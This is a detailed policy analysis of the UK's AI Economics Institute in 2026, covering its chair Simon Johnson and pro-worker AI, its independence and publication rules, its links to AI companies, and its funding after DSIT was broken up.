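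The review also described a test on more than 1,300 professional tasks, which took experts an average of seven hours each. The best model's work was as good as the experts' or better in nearly half of cases. The tasks came with clear instructions, and much real work is messier. Still, an exposure score based on whether a chatbot could speed up a single step will miss an agent's ability to do the whole job.

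The cost of using AI models has also been falling by about 90% a year, according to an estimate cited by Bellon and colleagues. If AI can do a task for £100 and a worker can do it for £5, no firm will use the AI. At that rate, the AI would cost £10 after one year and £1 after two. The share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than workers can therefore jump even if the models don't improve. However, suppliers may not pass on all of their savings, and newer agents use far more computing for each job.

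Firms adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities improve, because they have to reorganise their work. The institute could reasonably update its adoption assumptions once or twice a year, but by the end of a two-year modelling project, its assumptions about capability would probably describe AI that nobody used any more.

The planned work with the AI Security Institute could be most useful for estimating future effects. That institute's staff test new models, sometimes before release, so they may see a change in capability months before it appears in any economic data. Economists mostly use exposure scores, which are judgements about what AI could speed up. They could also use test results to measure how reliable it is. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it will complete the task without an error only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 90%. A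 small improvement in a test could therefore determine whether a firm needs someone to check everything. But the AI Security Institute concentrates on dangerous capabilities, so the two bodies would need new tests of ordinary work such as bookkeeping or planning applications.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and runs long-term foresight projects, could help with effects that are harder to measure. It has published scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and another in which it disappoints. These are mostly described in words, so the AI Economics Institute's modellers could work out what each would mean for jobs, wages and tax receipts. The foresight team could suggest political or social changes that economists tend to leave out, such as a public backlash that stops hospitals from using AI they have already bought.

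## Who runs the institute, and how independent is it?

The AI Economics Institute is part of the government and has no legal protection from ministers. Ministers chose its chair, their priorities will shape its research, and the government will decide which results to publish. Its independence will depend mostly on the people it hires, and it was still hiring in July 2026.

### Who is in charge?

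A director was to run the institute under its chair, Simon Johnson, and a chief economist was to lead its analysis. In the launch paper, the UK government said it planned an advisory board of people from universities, business and "labour market institutions", which presumably include trade unions. It did not say whether this board would replace the expert panel that advised the Future of Work Unit.

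The institute is almost certainly part of the government, though the term "joint research organisation" suggests a separate body. When the UK government advertised for a director in July, it called the institute a "joint DSIT–HMT unit" and described the job as managing a directorate, which is a division of a ministry.

Johnson was the only person the government named for any of these posts in June. In July it was advertising for a director at £105,000 to £162,500 a year and had not yet appointed a chief economist. It expected the director to stay for at least three years and to build a team mostly outside London. Candidates had some reason to hesitate, because on 22 July, while the advert was still open, the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) confirmed that other ministries would take over DSIT's work.

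The new director would also have to agree with the two ministries how the institute would be governed. Ministers had therefore launched it before anyone had settled how much control they would have over it.

Neither June paper gives the length, hours or pay of Johnson's appointment, but his previous government role may be a guide. In November 2025, ministers made him one of three AI Ambassadors. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, put the commitment at two days a year, ending on 21 November 2026. It also listed Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the AI Security Institute for ten days a year until December 2025. Ministers appointed both directly, which they can do without an open competition. If Johnson's new post is similar, he will have little time to supervise research, and the director and chief economist may matter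 more to the institute's independence than he does.

### Simon Johnson and pro-worker AI

Johnson is a British economist who has spent most of his career in the United States. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and 2008 and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He co-directs the MIT Stone Center, which studies inequality and the future of work. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for research on how institutions affect a country's prosperity.

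The thinking behind pro-worker AI owes a lot to *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson. Economists often expect new technology to raise wages by making workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson argued that this happens only if the technology increases what an extra worker would add to output and workers have enough bargaining power to get a share of the gain.

If a supermarket installs self-service tills and sells the same amount with half the cashiers, its sales per employee go up. But another cashier would now add almost nothing, so the manager has no reason to recruit or raise pay. If the supermarket instead bought a tool that helped its staff offer a service customers would pay for, an extra employee would become more valuable.

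Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical example is Britain's industrial revolution. For decades, factory owners produced far more cloth while most workers' pay rose little. Pay grew faster from the mid-nineteenth century, when newer industries such as the railways created skilled jobs and workers gained more political power. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that societies can influence which technologies companies develop and who gains from them.

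They applied this argument to AI in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), written with the labour economist David Autor. The paper called on the US government to tax labour and machinery equally, limit the surveillance of workers, fund research on tools that complement people, and set up a centre of AI expertise inside government. Johnson had proposed something a little like the institute three years before he became its chair, although that centre was meant to share technical knowledge among regulators. *Pro-worker AI, explained*, from MIT's Sloan business school, puts more of the responsibility on employers, who have to design and deploy AI so that it supports human judgment.

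Johnson is fairly gloomy about what will happen if nobody changes course. In the interview with Wong, published in July 2026, he said it was too early to be sure, but the likely "default" was that AI would replace many people who do fairly routine tasks. He said banks, for example, would still need people to look after clients, but AI could already do much of the processing and customer service, and help decide where to invest.

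### How much of this is in the prospectus?

The UK government asks in the prospectus "what are the conditions for pro-worker AI?", which is close to the title of the 2023 paper. The government's interest in new tasks and in how income is divided between workers and owners of capital also fits Johnson's work. He may have helped write these questions, or ministers may have chosen him because they already agreed with him. They had known his views for some time. According to the MIT Stone Center's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025), his job as an ambassador was to speed up adoption "while ensuring the benefits are broadly shared".

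However, the government did not include a question about unions or workers' bargaining power, although Acemoglu and Johnson thought these helped determine whether productivity gains reached wages. On 8 July, the minister Kate Dearden told the Business and Trade Committee that the government had that day launched a consultation on a related subject, technology that monitors workers, with options ranging from guidance to regulation (hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The institute could add to this work by comparing how pay changes when firms with and without a recognised union adopt AI.

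### Where do other economists disagree?

Some economists doubt that anyone can sort AI into tools that help workers and tools that replace them. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for others. For example, London's black-cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge less valuable, but let many people who lacked that knowledge earn a living as drivers. A study of black-cab drivers alone would find that the technology was bad for workers, even though it might have been good for people who drive for a living overall.

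Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, told a House of Commons committee that AI which complements workers would not necessarily benefit everyone. He said digital technology had turned bankers into relationship managers but may not have helped the tellers who had the jobs before. Firms might also hire people who already have the right skills instead of retraining their staff. If he is right, the institute should follow individual workers as well as jobs, because a job can improve while the person who used to do it ends up worse off.

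Philippe Aghion, another Nobel laureate, puts more emphasis on helping people adapt. In a lecture reported in STICERD's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion marks official launch of LSE's Huth Initiative* (2026), he said that AI would destroy jobs but could also create them. He recommended combining industrial policy, education and "flexicurity", a system best known from Denmark in which firms can dismiss people fairly easily but the state supports and retrains them. His advice is compatible with pro-worker AI, but a government that followed it would probably spend more on moving people into new jobs and less on steering the technology.

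Anton Korinek has warned that fully automating AI research could lead to an explosion in growth within three years, as Cole (2026) reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Korinek studies how to share the gains from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If AI reached that point, tools that complement workers might help fewer and fewer people, and governments would need to find ways to support people who could no longer earn much from work.

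The prospectus is broad enough for the institute to test all these views. But the question about pro-worker AI presupposes that such AI exists and that researchers can recognise it. They could start by checking whether tools that look pro-worker when a firm buys them still look that way a few years later.

### How does it compare with the AI Security Institute and the OBR?

The government modelled the institute on the AI Security Institute, and neither has anything like the legal independence of the OBR.

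| | AI Economics Institute | AI Security Institute | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unit within government | Unit within government | Act of Parliament |
| Appointments | Ministers chose the chair; open competition for the director | Ministers chose Hogarth as chair; open competition for the director | The Chancellor appoints the chair, with the consent of a committee of MPs |
| Agenda | Follows the government's priorities | Follows the government's priorities | Main duties set in law |
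| Publication | "Selected analysis" | No legal duty to publish | Legal duty to publish its main reports |
| Access to data | Negotiates with departments and companies | Negotiates with AI companies | Legal right to the government information it needs |

Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must work objectively, transparently and impartially, and has complete discretion over how it does so. In 2025 the Treasury minister Reynolds confirmed that this discretion covers the contents of its publications. The Chancellor needs the consent of MPs on the Treasury Committee to dismiss the OBR's chair, while no published rule would stop ministers from replacing Johnson.

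The same Act that makes the OBR independent also bars it from considering the effects of alternative policies, partly to keep it out of political arguments. The institute has no such limit, so it could compare a wage subsidy with a new apprenticeship. A law modelled on the OBR's could protect the institute, but it could also make it less useful unless Parliament left out that restriction.

The AI Security Institute has done well without a law of its own. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a government job advert that uses the institute's earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, put its staff at around 250, a mix of civil servants and researchers who could be working at leading AI companies. Another advert, *Director AISI*, had almost the same pay range as the one for the AI Economics Institute's director. Pay may be less of a problem for the economics institute, because economists at universities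 and the Bank of England usually earn far less than top AI researchers.

The AI Security Institute cannot make companies hand over their models for testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to models before release because of its expertise. The MP Charlie Maynard replied that the institute had produced only interim results for two of Anthropic's models because the testing window was too short. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, but called Britain's access "very tenuous".

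The economics institute could find it harder to win this kind of cooperation. A company that gives the AI Security Institute early access gets free help finding dangerous faults. It gets much less from a study of how much its customers have cut junior hiring, and the results could hurt its business.

### What counts as "selected analysis"?

In both June papers, the government said the institute would publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate". It did not say who would select the analysis, or whether the institute could publish something that a minister wanted to keep private. The institute inherited the work of the Future of Work Unit, which had needed agreement across government for its updates.

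There are good reasons to keep some work private. Ministers need to be able to ask about a tax change without prompting a rush to avoid it, and companies might share sensitive data only in confidence. But the phrase would also let the government publish good news and withhold bad news.

Even accurate studies can mislead if the government publishes only some of them. Suppose the institute completes five equally good studies of junior hiring at firms that adopt AI and finds changes of −6%, −4%, −2%, 0% and +2%, an average fall of 2%. If the government publishes only the last three, the average is zero, and readers will conclude that AI has no effect.

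Existing rules offer some protection. The publication protocol for government social researchers favours releasing finished research within 12 weeks, although neither June paper mentions it. People can also request unpublished work under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can often refuse if the work relates to a policy they are still developing.

The institute could publicly list each study when it begins, so that outsiders would notice if one was never published. It could also announce the release dates of its regular indicators in advance, as the ONS does. Neither step would require it to reveal confidential advice, and the director could propose both while agreeing the governance rules.

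### Can the government promote AI and assess its harms?

The ministries that set up the institute also want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. According to the UK government, the director's job includes ensuring that the institute's research "underpins both departments' policy agendas". This could mean giving ministers evidence before they decide or finding evidence for decisions they have already made, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

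The chair has a similar conflict. When Johnson became an ambassador, the UK government (2025) called him a "standard bearer" who would help businesses and public services take up "this brilliant technology". Unless ministers ended that role early, he spent more than five months both promoting AI adoption and chairing the body that studies its effects. The ambassador role took only two days a year, and he has publicly criticised how companies use AI. But it would have been better to end that role when he became chair.

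The government has combined these roles before. One senior official in DSIT was responsible for both AI opportunities and the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 Jade Leung, that institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between the two jobs and help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI.

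Burnham moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published on 24 July. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, which leads on AI adoption across the public sector.

The best defence of this arrangement is that ministers who promote AI also need to know if it is going wrong. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AI would keep public support only if people across the country shared in the gains. The Treasury has an even more direct interest, since it would lose tax revenue and pay more in benefits if many people lost their jobs. Ministers therefore have good reason to want honest analysis in private, but less reason to publish it, especially just before an election.

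The AI Security Institute's record is only partly reassuring, because most of its unfavourable findings are about foreign companies' products. The economics institute might have to report that a British government programme had put people out of work. A good early test of its independence would be whether it publishes a finding that embarrasses the ministers who fund it.

### Can AI companies supply both data and advice?

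The planned working group could let Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft influence which questions the institute asks and what data it uses to answer them. They would probably not need to falsify anything, because a company could offer detailed data on how much time its customers save and none on the customers who cancelled.

The companies also have close links with the economists who might check their figures. Korinek leads economic research at Anthropic, and two economists have become fellows of Microsoft's think tank, according to the University of Essex's *Essex Economists appointed fellows at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute* (2026). These links make it harder to fill an advisory board with experts who have no stake in the results. They do not make the economists' research wrong, though, and economists who work with a company may understand its data much better than outsiders do.

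A dispute at another public body shows how this can cause trouble. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. He took a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that this created a "clear conflict of interest". In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would stop commercially valuable information from being shared, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having a person step out of particular decisions.

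The institute will face the same questions once it has an advisory board with members from business. The government responds to the wider objection by saying that only the companies can see how people use AI at scale, so the institute would know less if it refused to work with them. Working with four competitors reduces the influence of any one of them, but all four would like the government to encourage AI use.

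It would be safer for the institute to get the companies' help with data without giving them influence over the conclusions. The institute could consult them on what their figures mean, choose its own questions, and publish board members' financial interests. Payroll records have the further advantage that no AI company controls them.

### Is it the first institute of its kind?

The UK government called the institute "the first government-backed Institute of its kind in the world". This is true only if "of its kind" has a fairly narrow meaning, because governments were already studying AI's effects on work.

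Germany's labour ministry set up an observatory for AI in work and society in 2020. Its staff track how AI is spreading and develop indicators of its effects, which is also part of the British institute's job. The observatory concentrates on work and social policy, while the institute also covers productivity, trade, competition and the public finances.

The United States has made several efforts of its own. At Congress's request, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in 2024. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor. The hub was supposed to produce regular analysis and plan for a range of scenarios, much like the British institute, but only for the labour market.

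The institute had a British forerunner, the Future of Work Unit. A minister told the House of Lords in April that the institute would supplement the unit "with a broader focus on the economics of AI", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That breadth is the best argument for the government's claim. None of these earlier bodies combined research on the whole economy with its own modelling and a direct link to a finance ministry. The institute may well be the first designed to combine all three, but as of June it had not yet done so.

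## How is it funded, and what happened to it after the government changed?

Ministers launched the AI Economics Institute without publishing a budget for it. Its first apparent funding came on 24 October 2026, when John Healey, the new Chancellor, announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and begun to break up DSIT, one of the institute's two parent ministries. The institute survived, but the government left it out of its main announcements about where DSIT's work would go.

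### Was there money for it in the £2.5 billion package?

Reeves announced the institute on the same day as £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technology, but the two best-known parts of that package were for other things. One was £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit, also called the Sovereign AI Fund, which would offer British firms finance, computing power and tailored support, according to Public Sector Executive, a magazine for public servants. The other was a programme to buy quantum computers, which the Morning Star put at £1 billion.

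Those two items make up as much as £1.5 billion of the total. The government did not mention the institute in its press release on the package, so there is no reason to think any of the other £1 billion was meant for it. The institute also doesn't fit the package's purpose, which Government Technology's *UK aims to win AI adoption race* describes as trying to keep promising AI and quantum companies in Britain. A team of economists inside government would do little for that.

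The institute therefore had to start on money that the Treasury and DSIT already had. DSIT was already paying the staff of the Future of Work Unit, but each new recruit meant spending less on something else. Ministers still gave no figure for its funding in June, when they listed the institute in *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the press release for the AI Adoption Summit.

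Starting this way meant ministers did not have to wait for the next spending review. But a team without a published budget is also easy to shrink, because ministers can leave posts empty or move people to more urgent work without anyone outside government seeing a cut in the figures.

### Where did DSIT's work go?

According to the Institute for Government, Rishi Sunak's government set up DSIT in 2023 to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower". Starmer later expanded it into the government's main digital department. Burnham then split its work three ways, largely reversing Starmer's change. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*, the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, and Burnham's team approved it.

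The government confirmed the split on 22 July in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and gave more detail on AI two days later. City AM reported where two of the large funding bodies would go.

| Part of DSIT's work | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
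| Sovereign AI unit | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI Economics Institute | Not named in the fact sheet or the later press release |

The AI Security Institute now has a clear place near the top of government. It shares an office with the new AI Taskforce, whose chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, according to the UK government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce and now attends Cabinet. Ministers said they wanted to copy the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which they said had shown what a unit could do if it was clearly accountable to the Prime Minister.

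Nobody gave the AI Economics Institute a comparable line of accountability. It may have been too small to list, since the fact sheet covers whole functions of government and the institute was a new team with no permanent director. Half of the team also already belonged to the Treasury. Another possibility is that officials had not decided by 22 July who would be accountable for it.

### Who answers for it now?

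Accountability for the institute was slightly confused even before the government changed. On 8 July, Kate Dearden, then a minister in the business department, told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute was part of DSIT's work. She also said her department was contributing to the Future of Work Unit, which the government had merged into the institute a month earlier.

At the same hearing, the MP Justin Madders complained that there had been little information about the unit since a press release in January. He asked how many people worked there, how often it met, which minister was accountable for it and when MPs could see results. Narayan said the institute, which succeeded the unit, had staff in both DSIT and the Treasury. He gave no number but offered to write to the committee with one. He answered questions about the institute that day but did not say which minister was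 accountable for it.

Since then, the evidence has pointed to the Treasury. On 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina, Healey confirmed the plan to open the institute to other G7 countries. The UK government said in a press release that this would involve sharing information and evidence "where it is in our interest". The release quoted Narayan only on the Sovereign AI unit's new competitions for British firms. The Treasury is also the only founding ministry that still exists in its old form.

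Healey is therefore the minister most likely to answer for the institute, but that is an inference from who has spoken about it. It could still be a joint unit, with either the Cabinet Office or the business department taking DSIT's place. The choice would make some difference to the work:

- **The Treasury alone.** The institute would be close to decisions on tax and spending, but would have to rely on other ministries for technical knowledge of AI.
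- **The Treasury and the Cabinet Office.** Its economists would have an easier route to the AI Security Institute's test results. They would also be working beside the Taskforce that is trying to spread AI through the public sector.
- **The Treasury and the business department.** This would bring together the institute, the government's survey of AI adoption and the officials who work on employment rights.

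Either way, the institute now has to deal with more ministries than in June. Burnham also moved policy on local economic growth from the Treasury to No.10 North, a new part of the Prime Minister's office. If the institute finds that AI is costing jobs in a particular city, the people who could respond may no longer work in the same building as its Treasury staff.

Burnham may get some of his advice on this subject elsewhere. His July reorganisation provided for a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI to support the Taskforce, and in October Downing Street was looking for its own adviser on AI and work. The new adviser could report the institute's findings to the Prime Minister, which would help strengthen the weak connection between its research and the departments. But if the adviser gathers separate evidence, the government will again have two teams working on the same question.

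### Is the £10 million for the institute?

Healey published most of his plans for AI four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to lead national work on how AI affects employment and industry and how the country should prepare. The Treasury said this would address workers' concerns about AI replacing their jobs and help the government get people into work.

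That is very close to the institute's own purpose, and it would be strange to pay a different team to lead the same work. Healey also used the money much as Reeves had used the institute in March, to reassure workers within a plan that was mostly about technology and companies. He promised an approach to AI "that doesn’t leave workers behind", and the funding was the item that dealt most directly with how AI would affect their jobs.

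But the Treasury did not name the institute when it described the money. Some of it could go to the ONS for better statistics, for example, or to the business department for surveys. The description also gives no start date or number of years, so the total could be £10 million or several times that.

It is also unclear whether the money is new. The Treasury called the sums for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI unit "additional", but did not use the word for the £10 million. This is weak evidence, because press releases are not always worded that carefully. If the Treasury and DSIT were already spending, say, £4 million a year on the institute, the total would rise to £14 million if the £10 million is new, but only to £10 million if it includes the existing spending.

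In the Budget on 28 October, HM Treasury looked ahead to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. The review will be a better test of whether ministers want the institute to last, because spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years. Funding the institute through one department's budget would also settle which department is responsible for it.

### How does it compare with the rest of the package?

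Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, put the October plans at more than £600 million, then at more than £700 million on Budget day. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totalled the separate items at £621 million, two thirds of it for security.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
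| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra |
| Centre to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI unit | £60 million extra |
| Understanding AI's effects on jobs and industry | £10 million a year |

Ministers used the AI Security Institute as the model, so it is the most natural comparison. The Treasury did not say what period the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million covers, which is on top of its existing funding. Over four years it would be £30 million a year, three times the annual funding for work on jobs, and over two years it would be six times as much.

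Some of this gap is reasonable. Testing the most capable models takes a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies would also like to hire, while much of the data economists need comes free from other parts of government. But the gap also reflects which risks ministers consider urgent, since a cyber attack can do damage in a day and a fall in graduate hiring takes years to show up clearly.

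AI companies also made a firmer promise to the biosecurity project than to the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the project's new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, whereas in June they had promised the institute only collaboration and "insights". Economists could use credits too, for instance to classify millions of job adverts by task, but data on how British firms use AI would be more useful to them.

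### How many people would £10 million pay for?

Suppose the institute gets the whole £10 million and pays an average salary of £65,000, which is enough for fairly experienced analysts. Employers' National Insurance adds £9,000. A pension contribution of 29% adds nearly £19,000, and office space, equipment and training might add another £12,000. Each person would then cost about £105,000 a year.

| Share spent on staff | Number of staff | Left for data and outside research |
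|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | £5 million |
| 65% | 62 | £3.5 million |
| 80% | 76 | £2 million |

On that estimate, the AI Economics Institute would be between a fifth and a third of the size of the AI Security Institute, which has around 250 staff. The estimate depends a good deal on pay. If ten of the staff were specialists who cost twice as much as the others, the AI Economics Institute could afford ten fewer people overall.

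A team of 50 to 75 economists and analysts would be large for a research group on a single subject. It could probably run the dashboards, build one or two models of the economy and carry out several studies of firms at once. It could not do everything in the prospectus equally well. The prospectus has eight questions for the researchers and four for the modellers, which would leave about five people for each question, and fewer after subtracting managers and the staff who negotiate for data.

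The institute's cost is small compared with the spending it is supposed to inform. The November 2025 Budget put £1.5 billion into apprenticeships and the Youth Guarantee. If that covers three years, it comes to about £515 million a year. The institute would pay for itself if its evidence made this spending 2% more effective, which would require ministers to act on that evidence.

### What has the institute produced?

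The institute's main published research is the brief on entry-level hiring, which came out on the day of the launch. Narayan described it to MPs as a "first significant publication", but the institute largely inherited it from the Future of Work Unit.

| Date (2026) | Output or step | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Launch paper and prospectus | Plans for the organisation and its research |
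| 8 June | Brief on entry-level hiring, with LinkedIn | Research begun by the Future of Work Unit |
| 8 June | Agreements with AI developers and other companies | Voluntary promises to cooperate and share data |
| July | Work with the ONS on measuring AI in the national accounts | Recommendation due by March 2027 |
| July to 3 August | Advert for a director | Recruitment; the chief economist's post was also empty |
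| 31 August | Plan for cooperation with G7 countries | Intention, with no projects named |

Most of these are preparations, which is normal for a research body in its first six months, particularly one that lost a parent ministry after six weeks. A careful study of hiring at firms that adopt AI could easily take a year once the researchers had the data. In June they did not have it.

Ministers have sometimes talked as if the institute were more established than it is. In his closing remarks to the committee in July, Narayan listed it with the AI Security Institute, the Sovereign AI unit and the research agency ARIA as bodies that had together "built world-leading positions". The AI Security Institute could reasonably claim that, but the AI Economics Institute was one month old and still recruiting. In its August press release, the government more accurately wrote that the institute "will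 strengthen understanding" of AI's economic effects, and cited no findings.
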